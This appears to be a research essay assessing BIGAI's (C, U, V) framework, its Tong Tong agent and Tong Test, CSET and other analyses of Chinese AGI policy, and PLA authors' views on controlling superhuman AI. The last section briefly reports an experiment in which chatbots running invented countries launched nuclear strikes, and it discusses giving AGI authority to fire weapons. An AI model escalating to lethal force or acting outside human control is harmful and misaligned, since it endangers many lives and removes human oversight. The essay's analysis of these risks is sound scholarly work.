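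CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* reports that the institute has recruited about 30 leading scientists from American and British research universities, several of whom had trained under US government programmes. Its premises have room for 1,000 staff. It works so closely with the AI centres of Peking and Tsinghua universities that CSET describes them as operationally merged.

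CSET called BIGAI unique among Chinese AI laboratories in openly making AGI its only mission. In the full study, CSET argued that Zhu's earlier research, his professional network and his openness to other methods made the project credible. These are good reasons to think BIGAI's scientists are able and serious, but weaker reasons to expect the method to work, especially as material about the institute was only starting to appear when CSET wrote.

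### Skills, values and the part that chooses

*A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhu co-authored, gives the fullest account of the method. It describes any agent, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, as a point in a space with three parts.

*U* is the agent's set of skills, which the paper calls "potential functions". Each skill takes in a scene *x*, such as an image or a sentence, and produces an output, such as the names of the objects in view. A skill's parameters change as the agent learns. There are an enormous number of possible skills, but an agent has "activated" only those it performs above some threshold of accuracy.

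*V* represents what the agent cares about. Each dimension is one value, such as health, wealth or peace, and the values fall into three levels. The lowest, *V*₀, covers the agent's own needs, including safety and comfort. *V*₊ covers its dealings with other individuals, including reputation and responsibility, and *V*₊₊ covers the community. He and colleagues expect an agent to move up a level once it has largely satisfied the one below.

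*C* is the cognitive architecture, which chooses among the values and skills and turns them into tasks. It relies on "parse graphs", diagrams in which the nodes are things and the links are relations between them, such as "the pot is on the stove". It works in four steps:

1. A value selector picks the values that matter now. It uses the agent's profile, written *θ*, which records its inborn preferences and the norms it has learned.
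2. A skill selector picks the skills that could raise those values in this scene.
3. An understanding module uses the skills to draw a parse graph of the scene as it is.
4. A planning module draws another graph, of a future scene in which the chosen values would be higher.

A task is a path from the present graph to the future one. The agent then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the largest expected total of *γᵗr*, where *r* is the reward at time *t* and *γ* is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The results change the agent's skills, selectors and eventually its values.

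The paper doesn't specify most of these functions, including the rule by which the value selector decides. The selector's formula contains only the values and the profile, although the accompanying text starts from a hungry agent in a kitchen. The agent's hunger presumably enters through *V*.

### Two agents in one kitchen

He and colleagues mention that a very diligent agent might put finishing its work before comfort. Adding a rule for the selector turns their remark into a small example. The rule and the numbers here are invented.

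Two agents with the same skills are in the same kitchen. Dirty plates are on the counter, there is a sofa next door, and both agents are tired. On a ten-point scale, each is 4 points short on responsibility, because of the plates, and 5 points short on comfort. The selector multiplies each shortfall by its weight in the agent's profile and picks the larger result.

| | Weight on responsibility | Weight on comfort | Pull of responsibility | Pull of comfort | Value selected |
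|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent agent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | Responsibility |
| Easygoing agent | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 | Comfort |

Nobody has given either agent an instruction. The diligent agent selects its skills of recognising, carrying and washing dishes. Its present graph contains "dirty plate on counter" and its future graph contains "clean plate in rack", and it gets from the first to the second by washing up. The easygoing agent selects walking and sitting. Its graph of the same room mostly represents the sofa, because the understanding module works with whichever skills the agent has selected.

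The agents may not stay different for long. Once the easygoing agent has rested until its comfort shortfall is below 1, responsibility has the stronger pull, and it washes the plates. The diligent agent sits down once its responsibility shortfall is below 1.25. An hour later, both might be on the sofa with the kitchen clean. Values of this kind mainly affect the order in which an agent does things, or what it drops when time is short.

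An engineer could get the same behaviour from ordinary reinforcement learning by giving two programs different rewards. But in reinforcement learning the engineer usually fixes the reward for one task in advance, whereas a (C, U, V) agent derives many tasks from its standing preferences and can acquire new preferences, though someone still has to set the initial ones.

### Big data and small data

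Zhu sums up his approach as "small data for large tasks", as opposed to "large data for small tasks". In the abstract of his 2025 talk at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, he wrote that he helped pioneer data-driven research in the early 1990s and had argued for the alternative since 2010 (ICLR's *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*).

Small data is attractive because a system that can combine what it has learned needs far fewer examples. Suppose a household robot must learn to perform 20 actions on 50 kinds of object, and each thing it learns takes 1,000 examples. Learning every pairing of action and object separately would take a million examples. Learning the 20 actions and 50 objects once each, then combining them, would take 70,000. This reduction depends on the parts combining cleanly, which they don't always do. For example, a robot that has learned about cutting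 and about glass separately still has to learn what happens when it tries to cut glass.

"Large data for small tasks" fairly described the image classifiers of the 2010s, each of which needed many labelled photographs to do one task. It fits language models badly, because they use even more data but can attempt thousands of tasks. Peng and colleagues partly accept this, writing that language models generalise across tasks "within the language domain", but they object that the models don't generate their own tasks and can't cope with unexpected situations in the physical world.

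How small BIGAI's data are depends on what counts as data. An agent in a simulator can practise the same movement a million times without using any photographs or text, but the practice is still data. He and colleagues are also flexible about how an agent's parts learn. For the module that draws parse graphs, they suggest an object detector and a second neural network, both trained on "large-scale labeled datasets". In that design, "small data" could describe how the whole agent learns a new task, but not how its components were trained.

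### Tong Tong

BIGAI's demonstration agent is Tong Tong, a simulated girl who looks three or four years old. Her name repeats the first character of 通用, "general". Zhu described the agent's development to the broadcaster CGTN in March 2026, and Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* printed his remarks.

Tong Tong's first world was a desktop with toys on it, which the agent learned to pick up, move and stack. The team then enlarged the world to a room, where Tong Tong could walk, dance and turn somersaults, and later to an apartment with three bedrooms and a washing machine. They added simulated parents and grandparents, then a younger brother, Tian Tian. About 18 months before the interview, the team sent the agent to a kindergarten. By 2026 it was in an "AI Town", where it had to go back and forth between characters to work out who was responsible for something that had happened to a cat. CGTN says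 Tong Tong handles household chores and picks up clues.

All of this happened in software. BIGAI's researchers, not Tong Tong, chose each new setting and decided when the agent was ready for it. It is much less clear how much of the agent's behaviour in each setting they also programmed, and Zhu's remarks don't explain it. On screen, a character that moves a toy because a programmer listed "move toy" among its options looks the same as one that worked out for itself that the toy was in the way.

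A simulator can also make tasks easier. A program can be given the exact location of every object, which removes most of the difficulty of seeing, and simulated cups don't slip the way real ones do. The cat investigation would be impressive if Tong Tong found the culprit even when the characters gave answers nobody had prepared, but much less so if the solution was one of a few fixed paths through a story.

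Zhu calls Tong Tong "really the first AGI agent". He and his colleagues define AGI as the process of learning in the (C, U, V) space, not by how much a machine can do, so a toddler's abilities are enough to qualify. Most other writers would require far more. The team reserves the name "Tong Agent" for an agent that has reached the human level in C, U and V.

In the ICLR abstract, Zhu made two stronger claims, that Tong Tong is "self-conscious" and that its intelligence, as measured by the Tong Test, matches that of a child aged three to four. The second claim can at least be checked against the test.

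### How the Tong Test scores an agent

Peng and colleagues ask whether 101 tasks would be enough to make a system general if 100 aren't. They reason that if *N* tasks don't suffice, neither do *N* + 1, and conclude that a general agent must be able to handle an unlimited number. The argument has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap, in which adding a single grain never turns a few grains of sand into a heap, and the same reasoning would prove that heaps don't exist. They still have a practical point, because a test with a fixed list of tasks rewards developers who prepare for those tasks.

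Their solution is to generate tasks. They define a task as a pair (*φ*_initial, *φ*_target), where each *φ* is a set of world states that share certain chosen features. Filling a cup, for example, means going from any state where the cup is empty to any state where it is full, wherever the cup is. Software can then sample objects, layouts and relations to build a new three-dimensional scene for each trial. People can enter some scenes through virtual-reality headsets, so the agent has to deal with behaviour nobody programmed.

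The test grades five abilities: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each has five levels, which Peng and colleagues base on infant developmental milestones, the judgement of AI experts and how AI has developed so far. A sixth scale, also with five levels, covers values, from physical survival through emotional and social values to the good of the group.

Tasks usually combine several of these dimensions. Clearing a table, in their example, might need vision at level 2, motor skills at level 3, reasoning at level 3 and values at level 2. The agent's result is a list of six numbers, one for each dimension, showing the highest level at which it can complete the tasks. For an agent that is good at language and poor at motor skills, the list might be 3, 4, 3, 1, 2, 2.

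Three details of the scoring would need settling before anyone could use it to compare machines.

Peng and colleagues don't say how often an agent must succeed at a level to earn it. If one success were enough, an agent that succeeds at level 4 tasks only a tenth of the time would have an 88 percent chance of earning level 4 within 20 attempts. They also give no way to rank two lists of scores, so it isn't obvious whether an agent that scores 5 on language and 1 on everything physical is more general than one that scores 2 on everything.

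The third detail matters most for language models, because the platform uses software from its own library to supply any of the abilities an agent lacks. A chatbot with no body would therefore rely on BIGAI's software to see and handle objects during the test, and its score would partly measure that software.

The value scale is the most original part. The tester puts the agent in a room without giving it a goal and watches what it does. If the agent moves a cup away from the edge of a table, the tester infers that it values safety. This inference is shaky, because the agent might prefer tidy tables or have learned a habit about cups and edges. Testers could separate these explanations by changing the scene. For example, if a soft toy were on the edge instead, an agent that cares about tidiness should still move it, while one that cares about safety should leave it alone. The platform is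 well suited to this because it can easily produce new scenes, but the kitchen example shows that the tester would also have to watch for long enough and note what the agent does first.

### What BIGAI has shown

Peng and colleagues proposed the test but reported no agent's scores, and He and colleagues offer theory without experiments. The claim that Tong Tong matches a child of three or four therefore rests on BIGAI's own assertion. Its researchers built the agent, the simulator and the test, and the paper proposing the test allows its scenes to be used for training too. New scenes for every trial reduce the risk that the agent has memorised the answers, but they come from the same generator, with the same physics and furniture.

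The coverage abroad is less independent than it looks. In March 2025 *Science* carried an article about Zhu's work, "AI gets a mind of its own", which BIGAI reposted under the headline *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* ("Science magazine reports Chinese research team's AGI breakthrough"). According to a note at the end, BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute supported the article. In the article, Zhu compares language models to parrots, which repeat words, and AGI to crows, which pursue their own goals in the real world. It is useful as a statement of his views, but it isn't evidence that *Science* or any outside scientist had examined his work.

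Zhu's team has produced some work that other researchers can check. SQA3D is a dataset that tests whether a program can work out where it is in a three-dimensional scene, from a first-person view, and answer questions about its surroundings. It is an ordinary benchmark with a fixed list of questions, the type that the Tong Test is meant to replace. Zhu told CGTN that most company executives who talk about AGI use the term to raise funds. His own claims about Tong Tong would be easier to tell apart from theirs if outsiders could run the agent. By 2026, organisations that don't sell language models had been testing them for years.

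The mathematics doesn't fill the gap. He and colleagues treat learning as movement through the space and ask when it stops. In their simplest case the agent's state *z* = (*C*, *U*, *V*) follows d*z*/d*t* = *Az*, where *A* is a fixed symmetric matrix. They show that learning settles down if all of *A*'s eigenvalues, which act as rates of growth, are negative. But all the parameters then shrink towards zero. A parameter that starts at 1 and has a rate of −0.5 falls to 0.14 after four units of time. Measuring the parameters from a chosen resting point avoids this, but then the equation shows only that the agent goes to the point somebody chose for it. They also say that such a system might oscillate, which is a mistake, because a real symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues and can't produce oscillation.

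In a more realistic case, learning reduces an "energy" function *F* until it can fall no further. This standard result applies equally well to the idealised training of a language model. The paper leaves open the hard question of what *F* would be for a mind.

He and his colleagues describe three ways an agent can stop learning, using monkeys as the example. A monkey can lack the ability, as with flying. Its cognitive architecture can run out of new skills and values to select. Or it can see no point in going on, as with making fire, which they say monkeys don't value even though they could physically rub sticks together. If the framework is right, a machine with plenty of skill and few values should stall even when it has the data and computing power to continue, whereas a believer in scaling would expect it to keep improving as long as both lasted.

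Researchers could test this by making two copies of an agent with the same skills, data and computing time, and giving one of them more value dimensions. They would leave both alone in a simulated town for a month, then count the skills each had picked up without being asked. The framework predicts that the copy with more values would learn clearly more skills.

Its account of how values grow is easier to doubt. Parents go hungry to feed their children and soldiers risk their lives for their comrades, so people don't reliably satisfy *V*₀ before turning to *V*₊. The profile *θ* can account for such cases by giving some agents unusual preferences, but the hierarchy predicts less with each exception.

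The framework is also compatible with large models. A skill in *U* can be any neural network, so a language model could supply the language skill while *C* and *V* determine what it is used for. That would bring BIGAI quite close to scientists such as Tang Jie, who want to add missing parts to language models. CSET found that the institute had chosen not to pursue the very large models of OpenAI and Google, but it could still use one without training its own. Zhu's account of Tong Tong doesn't specify what produces the agent's speech. If a language model does, it may also be responsible for some of the detective work in AI Town, and finding out how much would require running the same model there without the value system.

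### Military ties

The documented military connections are Zhu's own, and the best documented are American. While at UCLA, he led two projects under the Pentagon's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative in which, according to an article BIGAI reposted, he worked on making machines more like crows. Tatlow (2023) reported in *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions*, for Newsweek, that the US government had given at least $30 million in grants for research he led. Pentagon funding continued while he was setting up a parallel institute in China.

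In a column, the office of US Senator Ernst says that Zhu became an adviser at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which it describes as supporting the Chinese military. Ernst is campaigning to end such grants, but the university's defence work is not in doubt. An advisory post shows that Zhu had contact with a university that works for the PLA, but not what he advised on or whether BIGAI has done any work for the armed forces.

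## Is the Chinese state deliberately pursuing AGI by other routes?

At least one part of the Chinese state is paying for a route to AGI that doesn't depend on ever larger language models, through its backing of BIGAI. Western analysts disagree about whether the institute belongs to a national effort to build AGI or is just one of many research projects the government supports.

Three separate questions are often treated as one: whether Chinese scientists seek AGI, whether the state funds them, and whether China's leaders see AGI as a race. Governments regularly fund researchers whose ambitions they don't share. The US government paid for some of Zhu Songchun's research, but few people would call that an American AGI programme.

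### The argument for a national effort

Hannas, Chang and their colleagues at CSET have built the case over several studies. Hannas was formerly the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, and the studies draw on public material such as policies, scientific papers and news reports. The argument has four steps:

1. China's 2017 AI plan made general AI a national goal and presented brain-inspired AI as a way to reach it.
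2. Leading Chinese scientists say they are working towards general AI, and their papers bear this out.
3. The state supports institutes that take different approaches, including large models, brain-inspired AI and embodied AI.
4. Using AI in factories, robots and cities earns money and gives AI experience of the real world, so it serves both the economy and the search for AGI.

The first step relies heavily on a plan that mentions general AI only once. CSET has since gathered the evidence for the other steps.

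### What CSET found in the scientific literature

In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), CSET described about 30 Chinese organisations whose work might lead to general AI. It sorted their research into mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. It also set out five ways anyone might reach general AI: imitating human behaviour with algorithms, copying the brain, simulating evolution on fast computers, building an intelligence unlike ours, and joining human brains to machines. CSET took these five from the international literature on AI, so they are not a list of Chinese programmes.

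The study defines general AI very broadly, to include software that works in unfamiliar circumstances with more autonomy, and the team uses the term as a synonym for "advanced AI". The study's example of the trend from narrow to general AI is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that companies were already using for customer service. By that standard, any country with a serious AI industry is pursuing general AI. The team also says that methods based on big data and heavy computing receive most of the resources in China, as they do elsewhere, so even in CSET's account the other routes were a minority interest.

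*China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) tested the scientists' public claims against their papers. CSET listed a dozen categories of ability or method that might lead to general AI, including memory, common-sense reasoning, artificial emotion and embodiment. It searched for papers from 2018 to 2022, judged them with a specialist's help, and then looked for more work by the same authors and institutes. The final collection had 850 papers by more than 2,000 authors. Sixty-one of the papers discussed AGI itself instead of a particular technical problem. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards general AI were genuine.

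The collection is good evidence that many Chinese scientists work on hard, basic problems in AI. It is weaker evidence of what they were aiming for, because CSET looked for work that leads to AGI "by design or default" and included papers on reproducing a human mental skill even if they didn't refer to the brain. A researcher who wants a program to learn from fewer examples could have a paper in the collection without having thought about AGI.

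The total of 850 papers also lacks a comparison. CSET left out thousands of papers on routine applications, so we can't tell from it what share of Chinese AI research is of this kind. Suppose one country publishes 50,000 AI papers, 2 percent of them on such topics, while another publishes 5,000, 10 percent of them on such topics. The first has twice as many relevant papers but gives the subject less priority. CSET also didn't run the same search on American or British papers, which would have shown whether China was unusual.

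CSET says that five Beijing institutions account for 70 percent of the collection, but it added up their separate totals, so a paper with authors from two of them counts twice. The overlap may be large. Xu Bo, for example, directs the Institute of Automation and is a dean at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and both are among the five. For a separate project, CSET found 4,078 Chinese papers on brain-computer interfaces, one of the three routes in the 2022 study, but reported that only a few had a specific AGI focus.

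CSET acknowledges the main weakness of its method, which is that it chose papers based on expert opinion that outsiders can't reproduce and would miss any secret research.

### Wuhan as a test bed

In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) make the bolder claim that two groups of AGI researchers from Beijing are using Wuhan, an industrial city in central China, to develop general AI by letting it learn from real life.

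The first group is the Institute of Automation, which announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform" in May 2021 with Huawei and a local development zone. The platform supplies AI services to the city's companies and laboratories. The second group centres on Peking University, which opened an AI institute in Wuhan in November 2022 with Zhu as chief scientist. It is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of artificial people that officials could use to predict the effects of their decisions. Zhu also mentioned monitoring how people move around large cities.

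According to Hannas and colleagues, the AI will learn from the city while helping to run it, become more general as a result, and then spread across the country. The simulator's developers make similar claims. Wu Zhiqiang, who manages the Wuhan institute, presented the simulator as a form of AGI driven by values and fundamentally different from language models.

However, the centrepiece of the first project is Zidong Taichu, a large generative model with a claimed 100 billion parameters, so half of the "alternative" in Wuhan uses the same method as American companies. The platform's slogan, 自主可控通用人工智能, which CSET translates as "autonomously controllable AGI", refers to technological independence rather than keeping AI under human control. In Chinese policy, 自主可控 normally describes technology that China can make and manage without depending on foreigners.

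The learning loop is mostly inference. A factory that uses AI to inspect welds will collect thousands of pictures of welds, which will make the AI better at that task. The study doesn't show that experience from one company has made the system better at a different task, which is what progress towards general AI would look like. The simulator has a similar problem, because its agents learn from a model of society that its builders wrote.

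Hannas and colleagues also say that a funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, published in January 2025, confirmed state backing for the simulator. The passage they quote asks for realistic simulations based on physical laws, in which AI agents interact with their surroundings, but it doesn't mention Wuhan or the simulation of societies. They call the document a guide to AGI research, but its title refers to "explainable and generalizable" (可解释、可通用) AI methods. The guide still helps their case, because another part asks for "humanlike cognitive learning", which shows national money going to research that many people would class as work on AGI.

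### Robots as a road to AGI

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China’s Embodied AI*, found the best evidence of official enthusiasm. They collected policies and events from 2023 to 2025, of which these are the most important:

| Date | Issuer | Content |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Beijing city government | Explore "new paths" for general AI, including embodied and brain-like intelligence |
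| November 2023 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Build a "brain" for humanoid robots from large models |
| October 2024 | National Library of Standards | A guide that grades embodied AI in stages, the last of which is AGI |
| February 2025 | Beijing city government | About 10,000 robots in use and an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) |
| March 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | First mention of embodied intelligence in the annual government work report |
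| April 2025 | Shanghai city government | A list of general AI tasks, beginning with computing and data for training robots |
| October 2025 | The party's Central Committee | Faster development of embodied intelligence and several other technologies |

The entries that mention general AI come from two cities and a standards body. The entries from the premier and the Central Committee mention embodied intelligence, which a government could pursue simply to get robots.

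Most of the statements linking embodied intelligence to general AI come from scientists. Zhang Bo, a senior Tsinghua professor, wrote in the overseas edition of People's Daily that embodied intelligence would advance AI to general AI. The most telling statement, however, came from a serving official, Wu Zhaohui, then vice minister of science. In March 2024 he said that China should develop general AI in several ways, and he listed embodied intelligence, groups of cooperating machines, and human-machine hybrids. This is close to CSET's own description of Chinese policy.

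Hannas and colleagues also counted Chinese papers on embodied AI from January 2022 to September 2025 and found a steady rise from 2023. They searched titles and abstracts for "embodied AI" and similar phrases, so the counts measure use of the label rather than how many researchers hoped to reach AGI. The count jumped in the quarter after Li's report, so some researchers had probably worked on robots for years and adopted the phrase once officials did. The numbers are also modest, with Tsinghua publishing the most at 43 papers, or about one a month. The team links an earlier bump, in the first quarter of 2023, to the opening of new research centres, but its timeline dates the Beijing centre to November 2023.

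Hannas and colleagues' main reply to sceptics is that practical applications and AGI are compatible goals. Sales of useful robots could pay for basic research, and robots at work would supply the data that general AI needs. This argument makes their theory harder to test, because every subsidy for a factory robot then counts as support for AGI. They concede that a body alone won't produce AGI, and that it is hard to tell how much of this research will bring AGI closer and how much will just produce better robots.

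Other Western specialists give AGI a smaller role in explaining the policy. MERICS (2026), a research institute in Berlin, attributes it to labour shortages, rising wages and a wish to keep whole industries in China, and includes "possibly" AGI in its list of expected benefits. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) write in *Embodied AI*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that leadership in this field could "in theory" put China ahead in a race to AGI.

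### Johnson's case for a strategy from the top

CSET mostly documents scientists, institutes and funding. In October 2025 Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, argued that AGI had become a top priority for the Communist Party itself. He sees the party as pursuing both breakthroughs in general AI, which would free China from dependence on foreign technology, and rapid use of AI across the economy, which would bring growth and make the party more popular.

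Johnson traces this strategy through Xi Jinping's speeches. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that AI was a way to win the initiative in global technological competition, and he urged scientists to enter AI's unexplored "no man's land" (无人区). In April 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success, he told the Politburo to seize the opportunity and gain the advantage in AI. Xi did not use the term AGI in either quotation. Johnson says that the 2018 speech presupposed ambitions for AGI and that the 2025 session tacitly endorsed them. He could be right, but a leader who wanted only the world's best industrial AI would have said the same things.

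Johnson's evidence from lower levels has a translation problem. In June 2025 the industry ministry called for "general large models and industry-specific large models" (通用大模型和行业专用大模型). He takes this as a sign that AGI had entered the core of industrial strategy, but the contrast with "industry-specific" shows that "general" here means serving many industries. He also cites general AI competitions in Inner Mongolia, with more than 120 companies, and in Anhui, with more than 300 teams. Both were contests for innovative applications, which fits "general-purpose AI" much better than human-level AI.

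Johnson's strongest evidence is the Beijing policy of May 2023, which explicitly called for new paths to general AI. It also called for shared computing power, better language models, and AI for medicine, finance and self-driving cars, so the new paths were one part of a broad programme. He is right that official use of the term "general AI" spread quickly after that. He treats local policies as trials of a central strategy, but Chinese cities also compete for companies and investment, and a fashionable phrase helps them attract both.

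### The case against

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence of an AGI effort directed from the top, and that the story of a race suits American companies. OpenAI has used that story, saying that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*. CSET has a smaller interest, since it regularly ends its studies by asking Washington to fund more monitoring of Chinese science. Neither interest shows whether the claims are true.

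Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, is more categorical. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve many industries and services. He described China as competing in several races at once: making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them, and putting AI into physical products such as cars and robots. He attributed much of this to China's weakness in computing power and capital, which would give it reason to compete elsewhere if it expected to lose a contest to build ever larger models.

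In his newsletter essay *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Chan writes that Chinese researchers and company leaders talk openly about AGI, while officials rarely do. Despite their contrasting headlines, he and CSET both think that many Chinese scientists seek AGI and that the government wants AI throughout the economy. They disagree about whether officials see spreading AI through the economy as a way to achieve AGI.

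Chan's unqualified claim about goals goes beyond his evidence, which shows only officials' priorities. A government can have a distant goal without including it in this year's plan. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by Sinolytics, a consultancy that advises companies on China, takes a middle position. It says that China has not made AGI an official national goal, but that the idea has become steadily more common in policy and that the Politburo discussed it in April 2023.

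### Two plans that both sides must explain

The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 contains something difficult for each side to explain. It predicts that AI will bring a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces and deep changes in the relations of production. In Marxist terms, that is a change in the basis of society, far more than a ministry would normally promise from new office software. The plan also calls for large models for science and new AI-driven ways of doing research. People who read it as only industrial policy have to explain why it predicts such large changes.

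The plan aims for more than 70 percent adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Johnson says the plan in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but these targets measure how many people use AI and would be just as easy to meet if AI stopped improving. An AI agent that books trains or checks invoices would count towards them without being general in his sense.

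The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is similarly ambiguous. MERICS and Chan both report that it prioritises embodied AI. On CSET's reading, this puts a favoured route to AGI in the country's main planning document, while Chan sees it as drawing on China's strength in batteries, sensors and electric vehicles, which share suppliers with robots.

The plan's instructions on computing are more informative. Local governments had been building data centres to meet official targets, often without enough electricity or customers. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of commentary from Stanford University, the plan gives the central government more say over where new data centres are built. It also encourages companies to move to public cloud services, which about 28 percent of companies use in China, compared with about 60 percent in the United States. These measures are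 what one would expect from officials worried about waste and slow adoption, though central control could also help a government concentrate chips on one large project.

The plan uses its strongest language about semiconductors, calling for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. Chan compares China's drive to make its own chips with the Manhattan Project. The drive shows that when the Chinese state badly wants one thing, it sets priorities at the top, gives a leading company the job of coordinating many others, and pays for years of work with uncertain results. Nobody has identified a similar campaign for AGI. CSET could answer that the chip drive is the first stage of one, since every route to AGI needs chips, but phones, cars and missiles need them too.

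### Budgets, computing power, targets and secrecy

A theory about the state's intentions should predict something that its rival doesn't. Here is roughly what each would lead us to expect:

| | If the state is racing to AGI | If the state is spreading AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Large sums reserved for general AI | Subsidies for users, robots and chips |
| Computing power | Concentrated on a few research teams | Shared among many companies |
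| Targets | Dates for reaching human-level abilities | Rates of adoption |
| Secrecy | Limits on papers and advanced models | Open publication and exports |

The public record on budgets points more towards adopting AI than pursuing AGI. CSET gives no estimate of state spending on general AI, and the 100 billion yuan in Beijing's robot plan is the intended size of an industry, not a research grant. A new $138 billion national venture capital fund is meant to support embodied AI, but also other technologies. Private Chinese investment does not make up for this. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of about $160 billion each. If Beijing believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others, it would have good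 reason to close some of that gap with state money.

**Computing power** points the same way, though less clearly. Wuhan's AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024 and reportedly served 300 companies. An Nvidia H100 chip delivers about one petaflop at the precision usual in AI work, so if the centre counts in the same way, it equals about 400 such chips. Liang Wenfeng has credited DeepSeek with the equivalent of 20,000. The whole city expected to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, or perhaps 30,000 chips, for all users. American companies are installing hundreds of thousands. Computing power is a weak test of the other routes because their supporters claim that AI modelled on the brain, or trained in the real world, needs much less of it. If they are right, a serious programme might need few chips. We would then expect to see the money in laboratories and robots instead,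 so the question of the missing budget remains.

The plans set many dates for adopting AI but almost none for reaching a given level of ability. The grading guide for embodied AI comes closest to setting such a target, since AGI is its top stage, but engineers use the scale to describe machines, and it doesn't require anyone to build AGI.

**Secrecy** is the most interesting test because it may be changing. CSET could write its studies only because Chinese scientists publish so much. Chinese companies also give away some of their best models. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi again praised open source. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no official pressure to close their models, although news reports suggested that Beijing was considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones. Such limits would show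 that the government had begun to see these models as strategic assets, but they would be weak evidence that it was pursuing AGI, since governments also restrict exports of drones and rare metals.

Published work can't rule out a secret programme, but researchers who join one usually stop publishing openly. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. CSET's 2023 study names ten especially productive authors, including Xu Bo, Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi, and its other studies identify many more. An analyst could check every year whether they were still publishing on the same subjects. Huang and Zhu both published after 2023, and Zhu's team described its theory of AGI in detail in 2026. Publishing that much detail seems inconsistent with a belief that the theory would decide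 the balance of power.

### Do China's leaders see a race to AGI?

Xi's statements in 2018 and 2025 show that he thinks China is competing over AI. It is unclear whether he and his colleagues also think that once one country builds general AI, the others won't be able to catch up.

The critics rely heavily on the leadership's silence about AGI, and an example with invented numbers illustrates how strong this evidence is. Suppose that leaders racing to AGI would, out of discretion, omit the term from half of their public accounts of Politburo meetings on AI, and that leaders interested mainly in adoption would omit it from 90 percent. An analyst who initially thought a race as likely as not would put the chance at 36 percent after the omission in 2018 and 24 percent after the second in 2025.

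In the April 2023 discussion that Sinolytics reports, the Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. If the Politburo meant AGI, the same assumptions raise the chance of a race from 24 to 61 percent, so a single clear mention outweighs both silences. If it meant general-purpose AI, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the chance stays at 24 percent. Even a clear reference to AGI would show only interest in the technology, not a decision to race for it.

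Neither side can say much about the armed forces. CSET found two universities with PLA ties, Beihang and the Beijing Institute of Technology, among the 12 leading publishers on embodied AI, but both have large civilian engineering faculties and the counts don't separate military from civilian work. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledges that he can't see into the defence sector. His opponents can't either, since they also rely on public documents, and a city's robot plan is unlikely to show whether the Central Military Commission has ordered work on AGI.

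## Do PLA authors think superhuman AI can be controlled?

PLA authors insist that people must control military AI, but the ones foreign researchers have studied seldom ask whether people could control a system more intelligent than themselves. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng raised the question in their January 2025 essay but did not answer it. Most officers and defence engineers who write about control worry about more immediate problems, such as bad data, software nobody can explain, and enemies who break into it.

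### Rong and Hu's dilemma

In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu approach the question of control through deterrence. They consider whether AGI might become an ultimate deterrent, their term for a threat so powerful that nobody can actually use it, such as nuclear weapons held by two states that can destroy each other. They argue that AGI would react very fast, act decisively and feel no empathy, so an enemy couldn't hope for it to relent at the last moment.

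But someone has to hold the authority to fire intelligent weapons. If AGI doesn't have it, they wrote, AGI will deter much less, but if it does, people's lives depend on machines that have no connection with them. AGI's lack of human scruples makes the threat convincing, but it is also the best reason not to let AGI fire.

Rong and Hu cite one experiment on the danger of letting AI decide when to fire, in which large language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral posture. The researchers had chatbots run the governments of invented countries, and nuclear launches were rare. Nobody had trained the chatbots for command, so an AGI might behave much better or much worse. Even a system with only a 1 percent chance of firing by mistake each year would have a 26 percent chance of doing so at least once in 30 years. If two rival powers each had such a system, the chance that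 at least one would fire by mistake in that time would be 45 percent.

They say less about why keeping the trigger in human hands would weaken deterrence so much. People control the launch of nuclear weapons, and those weapons still deter. An attacker who weighs gains against losses will hold back if *p* × *L* is greater than *G*, where *G* is his gain from attacking, *L* is his loss from retaliation and *p* is the probability of retaliation. If human commanders would order retaliation only 60 percent of the time, they would still deter any attack for which the loss is more than about 1.7 times the gain. So an automatic trigger adds most in small conflicts, where the loss barely exceeds the gain, and very little in the catastrophic wars that an ultimate deterrent is supposed to prevent.

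This reasoning holds only if the commanders live long enough to give the order. An AGI-guided attack that killed them or cut their communications within minutes would push *p* towards zero, and Rong and Hu do warn that AGI would leave almost no room for strategic manoeuvre. Their argument for automatic firing therefore depends on the speed of such an attack.

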